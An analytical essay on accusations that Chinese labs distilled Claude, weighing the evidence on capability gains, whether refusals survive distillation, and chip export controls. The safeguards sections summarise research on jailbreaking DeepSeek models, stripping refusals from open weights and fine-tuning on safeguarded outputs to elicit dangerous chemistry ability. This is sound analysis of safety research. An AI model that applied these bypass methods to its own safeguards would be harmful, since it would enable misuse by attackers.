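Much of what makes a model good cannot be copied from its answers. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, so even 130 billion from Claude would be a small addition. A lab also can't learn from the answers how to keep thousands of chips working together or how to design a stable training run.

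Reinforcement learning also limits how much the exchanges could have helped, because Claude can supply tasks and grades, but the model being trained has to make the attempts itself. Lambert wrote on Interconnects that generating these attempts takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, and that the Chinese labs' published research shows they are very good at it.

In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), Beren Millidge argues that distilled examples mainly provide a "cold start" for reinforcement learning. A model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from, but a few good examples can raise its success rate above zero. After that, reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts produces the big improvements.

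Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a certain type of problem on each attempt. With 16 attempts per problem, it would find a correct answer to about 1 problem in 625. If distilled examples raised its success rate to 5% per attempt, it would find at least one correct answer to 56% of the problems, since 1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56. The examples would make training far faster, even though the model would still fail on 95% of its attempts.

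Millidge thinks labs could manage without distillation. DeepSeek had already trained a version of R1, called R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone, although the process was less efficient and the model's output was a little odd. A lab could also have its own model answer each question many times, keep the correct answers and train on those. Or it could hire experts to write examples, as American companies do. He believes Chinese labs prefer to distil because it is much cheaper.

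Millidge works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models, so he has an interest in the practice. He also gives the other side some support by saying that the real bottlenecks in reinforcement learning are varied, reliable environments and accurate checks on the results. If so, the tasks and grades that labs got from Claude may have helped them more than the answers they imitated.

The small number of exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in February suggests that they improved its models little. Lambert predicted on Interconnects that the effect on the company's next major model would be "negligible", and he suspected that a small team had done the work without most of its colleagues knowing. This reasoning applies only to the first accusation. The 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek over 14 days in July would come to 24 to 121 billion tokens at the same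 assumed lengths, though some of those exchanges were customers' requests.

Training on more text from a better model doesn't always produce a better student. Lambert wrote that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make a student worse. In his later post, he said that two leading open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, had struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller teacher often worked better. He thinks distillation is becoming less important as labs do more reinforcement learning, but he still expects it to help when a lab enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

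The timing also makes some claims doubtful. The September advisory says that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot would have had only a few weeks to collect the data and train on it. Lambert thought Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. The only distillation case involving Fable that Anthropic mentioned in its September report was Zhipu's. Older Claude models could still have contributed to K3.

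Losing access to Claude would probably slow the labs but not stop them. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, Kevin Xu, an investor who had visited all three companies, predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies, which have plenty of data from their own products. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are all independent, so by his argument the effect on them could be larger than on Alibaba or Xiaomi.

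### What benchmark results can show

By July 2026, Moonshot's best model, Kimi K3, rivalled Claude on many tests. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for K3, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). But Moonshot chose those benchmarks. British and American government evaluators found K3's hacking ability significantly below that of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

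Moonshot could have ended up with this uneven record by distilling Claude's coding ability but not its hacking ability, or by putting more of its own effort into coding. Lambert also says that Chinese labs' approach to benchmarks makes their models look somewhat closer to American ones than they are.

A distilled model that outperforms its teacher must have learned something from another source, but the teacher may still have contributed a lot. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) cites the cybersecurity abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 against the view that distilled models are always inferior. A version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet once outperformed the larger Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to good distillation from Opus within the company.

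### Signs of Claude in the labs' models

Some Chinese models occasionally say that they are Claude, which a small amount of training on Claude's answers can cause. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes fine-tuning the open model OLMo-3-32B on Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 1,000 everyday questions, after removing every mention of a model or AI company. OLMo then identified itself as Claude in 52.8% of its replies to questions about its identity, compared with 2.8% after training on answers written by people.

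The researchers think that OLMo had already learned from web text to associate this style with the name Claude. When they rewrote the answers in "caveman" English, the effect almost disappeared in two of the three models. A lab could therefore produce a model that calls itself Claude by training it on a tiny amount of Claude's text, or hide the use of much more by training the model to give its own name. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in turn, sometimes identifies itself as DeepSeek in Chinese.

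After the same training, a large Qwen model called itself Claude in about 40% of replies but did not adopt Claude's position on Taiwan. It still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China every time the researchers asked, whereas Sonnet 4 had called Taiwan's status contested.

Writing style offers better evidence. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) had 34 models from 11 labs write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models to name the author of each text without a list of candidates. Three of these judges, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, identified the lab behind at least 97% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

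All three judges attributed at least 89% of Kimi K3's texts to Claude. Two of the judges are Claude models, but the third, from Google, gave the same result. The result seems to reflect a change in Moonshot's models, because Fable 5.2 had correctly attributed 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, the two preceding releases.

A judge that doesn't recognise a new model may simply guess a famous lab. Desai and colleagues checked for this by looking at the judges' reasons. For most of the open-weight models they mistook for Claude, the judges cited few of Claude's typical traits, which suggests guessing. K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 were exceptions. The judges noted the same dry wit as in Claude's texts, and some also noted Claude's habits of returning to the opening at the end and putting spaces around dashes. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift.

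The evidence on MiniMax is mixed. The judges attributed most of M2.5's texts to Claude, which fits Anthropic's account if M2.5 was the model MiniMax was training during the campaign. But M2.5 was not among the exceptions, so the judges may have been guessing. They attributed most of the later M3's texts to OpenAI's GPT models.

Epoch AI mentioned an analysis of overused words and phrases that suggests DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, rather than Claude's. Epoch AI was unsure how much weight to give the analysis, and noted that people have also suggested that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

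Style can show that Claude's text influenced a model, but not whether it made the model more capable. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested for a different kind of connection by asking models about very obscure facts and comparing their mistakes. Models trained independently almost never give the same wrong answer, whereas models that share parameters do so on 30 to 55% of the questions both get wrong.

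Among 15 leading models, those from the same company were more alike in their knowledge of rare facts than those from different companies. This fits the view that labs do their own pretraining, but it is weak evidence against distillation, because a model could learn to program from Claude without picking up many obscure facts.

### The comparison that would measure the effect

To measure what Claude's answers contributed, a lab would have to train two models that differ only in that material:

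effect = score with Claude's data − score with the best available substitute

Both models would start from the same pretrained model and get the same computing power. Both would go through full reinforcement learning, since this could erase or increase an early advantage. The lab would then test them on new tasks, including kinds of work the Claude data did not cover.

Comparing training on Claude's data with training on no such data would exaggerate how much a lab depended on Claude, because a lab without Claude would use something else, such as its own model's best answers, an open-weight teacher or paid experts. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, the full method beat training without distillation by 12.3 points, but it beat distillation from the student's own successes by only 7.7.

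Only the three labs could run this experiment on the models they released, but Anthropic could approximate it if it kept the exchanges. It could take an open-weight model from before the campaigns, train one copy on a sample of Claude's answers, and train another on an open-weight model's answers to the same prompts. If Anthropic published both copies' scores, outsiders would learn much more than they can from the number of exchanges. Anthropic would need similar tests with the tasks and grades to cover the other uses of Claude.

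The result could also be expressed as time saved. If a lab's models usually improve by 2 points a month on some test, and Claude's data adds 6 points, the lab has saved about three months. This measure would come closer to testing whether the lab's progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

Anthropic's newer defences may provide a rougher test of how much the exchanges helped. If the defences cut the amount of Claude's reasoning the labs can collect by 90% or more, and that reasoning was important, the labs' next models should improve more slowly than their recent ones. But a change in the supply of chips could also slow improvement, and the labs may avoid a slowdown by distilling another model.

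## Whether safeguards survive distillation

Anthropic's main safety argument is that a lab can copy Claude's abilities without copying its safeguards. In February, Anthropic wrote that models built by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" them, and that the risk multiplies if a lab releases the model openly. By September, Anthropic was saying flatly that the safeguards "do not transfer". It published no data for either statement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* makes much the same argument, also without data. (The forum is an industry body that Anthropic helped to found.)

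The argument is that a student model gains its teacher's abilities but few or none of the teacher's refusals, and that the student's developer does not train equivalent refusals into it, so people can do harm more easily with the student than with the teacher.

Anthropic's safeguards also include traffic filters and account bans. These are not part of the model, so a student model can't learn them from Claude's answers. Whether Claude's refusals transfer to the student is an open question.

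### Dangerous abilities from harmless exchanges

A student model can gain much of its teacher's ability in the subjects that the exchanges cover. Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. It attributes this to the student learning general reasoning, which helps with nearly every task.

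The closest published test gives this claim partial support. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, a paper with Anthropic co-authors, trained open-weight models on harmless answers from a safeguarded Claude model and then tested them on dangerous chemistry. They measured how much of the gap between student and teacher the training closed:

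gap closed = (student after training − student before) / (teacher − student before)

If a student scored 2 before training and 3.2 afterwards, and its teacher scored 5, training would have closed 1.2 / 3 = 40% of the gap. The main student in the experiment closed about that much. But the harmless answers it trained on came from a closely related field, and answers about general science or engineering helped much less. The students' refusals had also been removed before the experiment began, so it measured only the transfer of ability.

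If closeness matters this much, the campaigns Anthropic described in February would have improved the distilled models' hacking ability more than their ability in biology. Anthropic said that Moonshot and MiniMax both targeted Claude's coding ability, and finding a flaw in a program to fix it takes many of the same skills as finding one to exploit it. None of the targets it listed was close to biology.

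### Whether refusals pass to the student

If a lab collects 100,000 of Claude's programming answers for supervised fine-tuning and none is a refusal, the data contains no example of how Claude responds to a request for malware. A lab would also have reason to discard any refusals, since a refusal doesn't show how to write a program. A model would learn even less about what Claude refuses from reinforcement learning tasks.

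In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) directly compared how knowledge and refusals transfer from teacher models to student models. They trained some small teachers on graduate-level science questions and others to refuse any prompt that contained certain words. They then trained students on the teachers' answers to ordinary prompts.

| What the students were tested on | Before distillation | After training on the teacher's text | After matching the teacher's probabilities |
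|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions answered correctly | 26.3% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| Prompts with the trigger words refused | 0.8% | 1.1% | 57.5% |

The teachers refused 99 to 100% of prompts containing the trigger words, but students trained on their text learned almost none of this behavior. Training students to match the teachers' probabilities transferred much more of it, but a lab distilling Claude can't use this method because Anthropic doesn't provide Claude's probabilities. Claude's refusals may also transfer differently from those in the experiment because they depend on what a request means rather than on arbitrary trigger words.

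A lab that wanted to copy Claude's refusals could ask it harmful questions and train on the responses, but this can make the lab's model less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three small models on them. They counted how often each model gave an unsafe answer to a different set of harmful prompts. After training, the rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Google's Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Meta's Llama-3-8B rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, which could be chance. o1-mini's own rate was 3.1%.

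Part of the problem seems to be that o1-mini often gave a careful partial answer instead of a plain refusal. Another model classed about a third of its responses as borderline for this reason. When the researchers removed these responses, the models lost less safety, and two ended up safer than they had started. So refusals can transfer through text, but a lab has to collect them deliberately and choose the examples carefully.

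### Subliminal learning and the shared base model

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a teacher's traits from unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. If the same thing happened with Claude, its refusals might pass to a student along with its programming answers.

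Refusals can be affected in this way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened a small Qwen model until it complied with 92 of 100 harmful prompts, up from 4. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the weakened model's answers to harmless prompts. The copy complied with 60 of the 100, while a control copy, trained on answers from the intact model, complied with 6. The share of the damage that passed to the student was

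(60 − 6) / (92 − 4) ≈ 0.61

For an older Llama model, the share at the same setting was 0.32.

In both cases, teacher and student began as the same model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a shared base model, meaning the same starting parameters, as a condition for the effect. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. As a model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. An instruction to love owls shifts these in a roughly constant direction:

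activations with the instruction ≈ activations without it + v

The vector v makes the model talk about owls, but it also affects unrelated output, such as which digits the model tends to write. These side effects depend on how that particular model arranges its concepts. Suppose that in one model, v makes the digit 7 slightly more likely. The training data for a student copied from the same model then contains slightly too many 7s, and one way for the student to reproduce them is to learn v, which also makes it talk about owls. In a different model, the direction for owls might make 7 less likely, so the same data would not push that model towards owls.

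Blank and colleagues tested both halves of this account. When they removed v from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. They also took vectors for ten traits from OLMo, a model from a different developer, and found that these vectors made OLMo worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written under the same instructions.

Even with a shared base, the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they trained the student with LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The effect disappeared when they updated all of the student's parameters. In one test, a student gave the wolf as its favourite animal in 50% of replies, but in only 13% when the researchers removed the standing instruction it had seen in training.

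Nothing suggests that DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax has Claude's parameters, so training their models on Claude's answers to unrelated questions should not pass on its refusals or any hidden flaws. Penligent, a security company, describes a larger experiment consistent with this, in which the firm CTGT used a DeepSeek model to improve the financial reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The OpenAI model got better at finance but showed no statistically significant sign of DeepSeek's selective answers to sensitive questions.

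### How DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models respond to harmful requests

A student model that inherits no refusals can still be safe if its developer adds them. DeepSeek's early efforts to do this were poor. In early 2025, Cisco tested several models on 50 harmful prompts, using an automatic jailbreaking program that rewrites prompts to get past a model's refusals. According to SecurityWeek, every attempt succeeded against DeepSeek's model, compared with 26% against OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% against the other models. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

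DeepSeek has since trained its models to refuse openly harmful requests. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. When they used simple jailbreaks, one of which had been public since the previous model, it gave harmful answers 98 to 100% of the time. Anthropic's February warning that dangerous capabilities could spread with "many protections stripped out entirely" is therefore too strong for this model, but the model's protections are easy to bypass.

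The best evidence on Moonshot comes from hacking tests of its model Kimi K3, which CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw, or from attacking a simulated company network. K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. It never gained full control of a target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, whereas those models did so in about half.

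These results don't show how K3 handles questions about biological or chemical weapons. CAISI had also evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, but reported only on ability and political censorship. None of these evaluations covers a MiniMax model, so they don't test this step of Anthropic's argument for the lab it accused of running the largest of the three campaigns.

### Distillation or the developer's choices

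A distilled model may have weak safeguards for reasons other than distillation. A model has no reliable refusals after pretraining, so any developer has to add them. DeepSeek would have had to do this even if it had paid people to write all its training examples. Cisco's testers suggested that distillation may have compromised the safety of DeepSeek's model, but they also named reinforcement learning and another training method as possible causes, and their test could not distinguish among the three. Another model in that test failed 96% of the time.

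The labs can shape their models' answers when they have a reason to. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Chinese regulation gives Moonshot a strong reason to control political answers in Chinese.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is a useful comparison because Anthropic later accused Zhipu of distilling Claude as well. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even under public jailbreaks, but never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models tested, though many more than the American ones. Its differences from the other Chinese models suggest that distillation alone does not determine how safe a model is. The comparison is weaker because Anthropic did not say when Zhipu's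 campaign began. The exchanges it counted date from June and July, so at least some came after Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June.

CAISI compared GLM-5.2, run from downloaded weights, with American models that had their developers' filters switched on. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the filters rather than from what the models had learned to refuse.

A lab could isolate the effect of distillation by counting how often its model refuses harmful requests before and after training on Claude's answers. The control student models in König and colleagues' experiment kept almost all their refusals after training on harmless answers, while Zhang and colleagues' students became less safe after training on refusals. Distillation could apparently preserve or weaken safeguards, depending on the data.

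### Open weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals with further training, a point CAISI makes about GLM-5.2. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China said that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Even if a distilled model inherited all of Claude's refusals, once its weights were released those refusals would mainly stop people who lacked the skill or money to remove them.

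Stripping refusals from the largest models may not work, though, and often makes them perform worse, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that developers can also make an open-weight model's safeguards harder to undo by leaving dangerous material out of pretraining, because the model then never learns what someone would want to recover. The model could still use such information if a user supplied it. A lab that did this would also have to filter any Claude outputs it later trained on, and Kaunismaa and colleagues' results suggest that filtering out only the openly harmful answers would not be enough.

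This objection weakens the claim that distillation makes models dangerous by removing safeguards, but it makes the transfer of abilities more important. If nobody can rely on an open-weight model's refusals, the danger depends mostly on what the model can do. Distillation then adds risk to the extent that it gives a lab's models dangerous abilities they would otherwise have lacked or gained later.

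There is some evidence of harm involving these models. The House report cites public accounts of an attacker who used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several South Korean banks in September and October 2026. The report does not establish that the model's hacking ability came from Claude, or that better refusals would have stopped the attacker.

Criminals have also used Claude itself, despite its safeguards. Anthropic's September report describes members of an extortion group who used it to break into companies and steal customers' data. Anthropic could ban their accounts and pass what it learned to the authorities. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither for copies that run on other people's computers. UK AISI points out that the developer gives up this control permanently when it releases the weights.

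## The export-control argument and the Blackwell claim against DeepSeek

Anthropic used its February accusation to defend US export controls on AI chips. On the same day, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on American chips that the US does not allow into China. The two claims rest on different evidence, but both became part of an existing dispute in Washington over which chips Nvidia should be allowed to sell to Chinese customers.

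### What the rules allowed in February 2026

Companies need a US licence to export advanced AI chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, the Commerce Department decides case by case on chips with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" below 21,000. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 and qualifies for case-by-case review.

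Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips exceed both limits. The department applies a presumption of denial to them, which means it normally refuses export licences. It does the same when a Chinese company wants chips for a subsidiary abroad.

An exporter of H200s must also show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers, and it can ship no more than half as many chips to China as it ships to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

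President Trump had announced the change on 8 December 2025, with the US government to receive a 25% fee in exchange, according to JD Supra. David Sacks of the White House and Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that selling advanced chips to China gives Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei less reason to catch up. Opponents feared the chips would help China's military. Six days before Trump's announcement, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, had urged the Senate not to allow such sales.

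The sales were still stalled in February. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on 22 April that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China because the Chinese government had not let companies buy them, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. AI Central reports that the two governments' conditions conflicted, because the US required the chips to stay in China while Beijing told companies to limit Nvidia purchases to their operations abroad.

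### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic made its case for the controls in a single paragraph of its February post. The argument has four steps:

1. People wrongly take the rapid progress of Chinese labs as evidence that export controls don't work.
2. That progress depends in significant part on abilities extracted from American models.
3. Extracting those abilities at scale requires advanced chips.
4. Controls therefore remain justified, because they limit both ordinary training and distillation.

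Many people hold the view that Anthropic criticises in the first step. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that scarcity pushed Chinese companies to find very compute-efficient training methods. An article in Lawfare calls the controls a "cautionary tale" because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data (model-generated training material) rather than to the most advanced chips. Some of that synthetic data could have come from American models, in which case Chatham House and Anthropic would partly be describing the same thing.

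Supporters of export controls already had another explanation for fast Chinese progress. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that DeepSeek benefited from gaps in the controls, including smuggling, stockpiling and early rules that let Nvidia sell China chips about as powerful as its American ones. On this account, the progress shows that the controls were too loose, whether or not distillation took place.

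The second step depends on how much the labs gained from distillation, which nobody outside them has measured. At a conference in July 2026, Chhabra said that American models were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and could have been 12 to 18 months ahead without distillation, which would mean distillation had halved the lead. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026), which reports his remarks, gives no method behind the longer figure. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that distillation "can only improve models to a limited extent" and doesn't fully explain the labs' progress. His testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), cites the labs' published research as evidence of real innovation.

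### How many chips distillation needs

Anthropic did not explain why extraction at scale would require advanced chips. Collecting Claude's answers doesn't require them, because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners provide. A lab only has to send text and save the replies. Even if the 16.55 million exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, the text would take up about 660 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

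Training on the answers does take chips, though not very many. A common estimate of the operations needed is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

where the active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. Suppose MiniMax collected 130 billion tokens, the top of the range estimated earlier, and used them all to fine-tune a model with 30 billion active parameters:

6 × 30 billion × 130 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

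One H200 running at 35% of its top speed would need about 780 days for this, so 100 would need about eight days. DeepSeek disclosed that it trained V3 on 2,048 chips of the same generation, and a cluster of that size could finish in about nine hours.

Reinforcement learning takes more computation because the student model has to make its own attempts at each task. If Claude had written 50,000 tasks and the student tried each one 16 times, at 100,000 tokens per attempt, the lab's chips would have to generate 80 billion tokens for one pass through the tasks. The lab also needs a good pretrained model, and producing one can occupy thousands of chips for months.

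The third step of Anthropic's argument is therefore wrong about collecting answers but reasonable about turning them into a leading model. In March 2026, *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), simply repeated Anthropic's claim that distillation at scale takes substantial computing power. A follow-up IAPS memo said that advanced chips let labs expand their distillation and use the outputs to develop and run their own models. The second claim is easier to defend.

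Training a model on Claude's answers does not require the newest chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 analysis, traced Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax's M2.7, released in January and April, to Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. Moonshot had disclosed that it used the H800, a Hopper chip that Nvidia made for China and could sell there until the US tightened its rules in October 2023. If the labs also used Hopper chips for the later training of these models, a complete ban on Blackwells would not have stopped them from using Claude's answers in it.

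### Distillation as a way round the chip shortage

On the opposite reading, labs distil because they are short of chips, so distillation weakens the controls. China had about 14% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and the United States about 74%, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security.

Anthropic itself had said something close to this. Chhabra (2025) said in his Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, that Chinese labs used distillation to "compensate for their deficit in compute". Less than three months later, Anthropic was stressing that distillation needs advanced chips. Both can be true if distillation needs some chips but far fewer than developing the same abilities independently. But needing fewer chips helps labs get round the controls, and Anthropic left that out of its argument for keeping them.

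The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that distillation generates training data on American infrastructure and leaves Chinese labs' limited computing power free for other work. Nathan Lambert made a similar point on Interconnects and added that getting access to a banned model was much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips and setting them up.

Whether this weakens the case for controls depends on how distillation and chips combine. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power, and distillation lets it do as well as a lab with 400. If distillation makes each chip four times as useful, controls that take away half the lab's chips cut its effective computing power by half, to 200 units. If distillation instead adds a fixed 300 units of work done on someone else's chips, the same controls cut it by only an eighth, to 350.

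Some of the uses of Claude that Anthropic describes, such as collecting answers for fine-tuning and tasks for reinforcement learning, are worth more to a lab with more chips. Other uses, such as having Claude grade answers or respond to requests from the lab's customers, make Anthropic's computers do work that the lab's own chips would otherwise have done. Nobody has published an estimate of the balance between these two kinds of use, so Anthropic's conclusion that distillation reinforces the case for export controls is possible but unproven.

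Many who see distillation as a way around the controls still support them. IAPS wrote in March that distillation partly circumvents the controls, and in its follow-up asked the government to consider distillation when it decides on chip exports. Lambert thought distillation was almost impossible to stop completely and expected restrictions on chip sales to have far more effect. Another article in Lawfare calls chip restrictions the government's most effective tool against distillation. As evidence that the restrictions work, it says that DeepSeek first tried and failed to train V4 on Huawei's chips, which significantly delayed the model.

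Others want to rely on the controls less. Chan lists distillation, smuggling, efficient methods and rented computers abroad among the likely reasons why Chinese labs have stayed close behind. He would keep the controls but put most of the effort into American AI, and he warns that the controls have pushed China to build its own chip industry faster. Chatham House argues that labs will get round any single point of control, and suggests also limiting who can query advanced models and how much. It doesn't discuss distillation by name, but those limits would cover it.

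Kevin Xu, the investor who visited the accused labs, thinks a shortage of data rather than chips drives distillation. He wrote on Interconnected that China has no equivalent of the American companies that pay software engineers and consultants to produce training data. One team told him it had tried Chinese vendors and found the quality poor. If he is right, a lab with plenty of chips would still want Claude's answers, but might stop wanting them once it could buy good data in China.

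### Anthropic's interest in the controls

Anthropic was already arguing for chip export controls before it accused the three labs. In December 2025, Chhabra told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He asked them to keep H200-class chips out of China, whoever made them, and to close the loopholes that let Chinese companies use American chips and models remotely. In a later paper on the US and China in 2028, Anthropic again called computing power the most important ingredient of advanced AI. It blamed smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation for keeping Chinese labs close behind, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*.

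Anthropic also stands to gain from export controls. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax compete with it, often at much lower prices, and controls make it harder for them to train and run their models. Anthropic also needs enormous numbers of chips, and chips made for China can use factory capacity that would otherwise supply American buyers, which the January rule is meant to prevent. *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from China's Fudan University, describes American companies as seeking government help to protect their investments from cheaper competitors.

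Chhabra replies that Anthropic has put national security ahead of its near-term profit by refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. That refusal loses Anthropic customers, but the company would still benefit in the longer term from weaker competitors, so the claim that distillation needs advanced chips would be more convincing with evidence from someone other than Anthropic.

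### The claim that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips

An unnamed senior Trump administration official said on 23 February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips and might release it as soon as the following week, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, and the US expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips.

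The official offered no evidence and declined to say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. On distillation, the official said only that the model had "likely" relied on models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic had already shared its findings with US government bodies, so the official's statement may not be independent support for its accusation. Anthropic's post does not mention Blackwells.

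DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington said Beijing opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and the expansive use of export controls, but neither confirmed nor denied the claim.

The Information had already reported in December 2025, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips were first installed in data centres in countries where Nvidia could legally sell them. After passing inspection, the installations were dismantled and the chips were shipped to China. Nvidia said at the time that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" but that it pursues any tip it receives, as ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia* reported.

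Two former national security officials from the Biden administration told Reuters that the news strengthened the case against selling chips to China. Chris McGuire said companies that break export controls can't be trusted to keep American chips away from the military. Saif Khan said DeepSeek's reliance on smuggled chips showed how few chips China could make itself, and that H200s would be a "lifeline". The news could also support critics who say the controls are too easily evaded to work.

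### Later evidence on DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April, about two months after the official spoke. In November, Unemployment Labs published the first technical evidence about the chips used to train it. Before training, a program fills a model with random numbers, and their arrangement depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of settings for those that best reproduced the traces in published models.

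The smaller version, V4-Flash, matched Blackwell chips with 148 cores, and the larger V4-Pro matched Blackwell chips with 152. In a search of that size, the best match by pure chance should reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. The best match for each of the six models that Unemployment Labs linked to Blackwells reached at least 49. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. (One of the six was Moonshot's Kimi K3, about which the US government had made a similar claim in July, as Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reported.)

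This is good evidence for the central part of the official's claim, and it means that any attempt by DeepSeek to remove the signs of American chips was incomplete. It shows only which chips DeepSeek used to initialize the models, but a lab would have little reason to then train them on a different kind. Assuming DeepSeek did not switch, Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells running for two to three months, with a plausible range of 750 to 6,000 chips.

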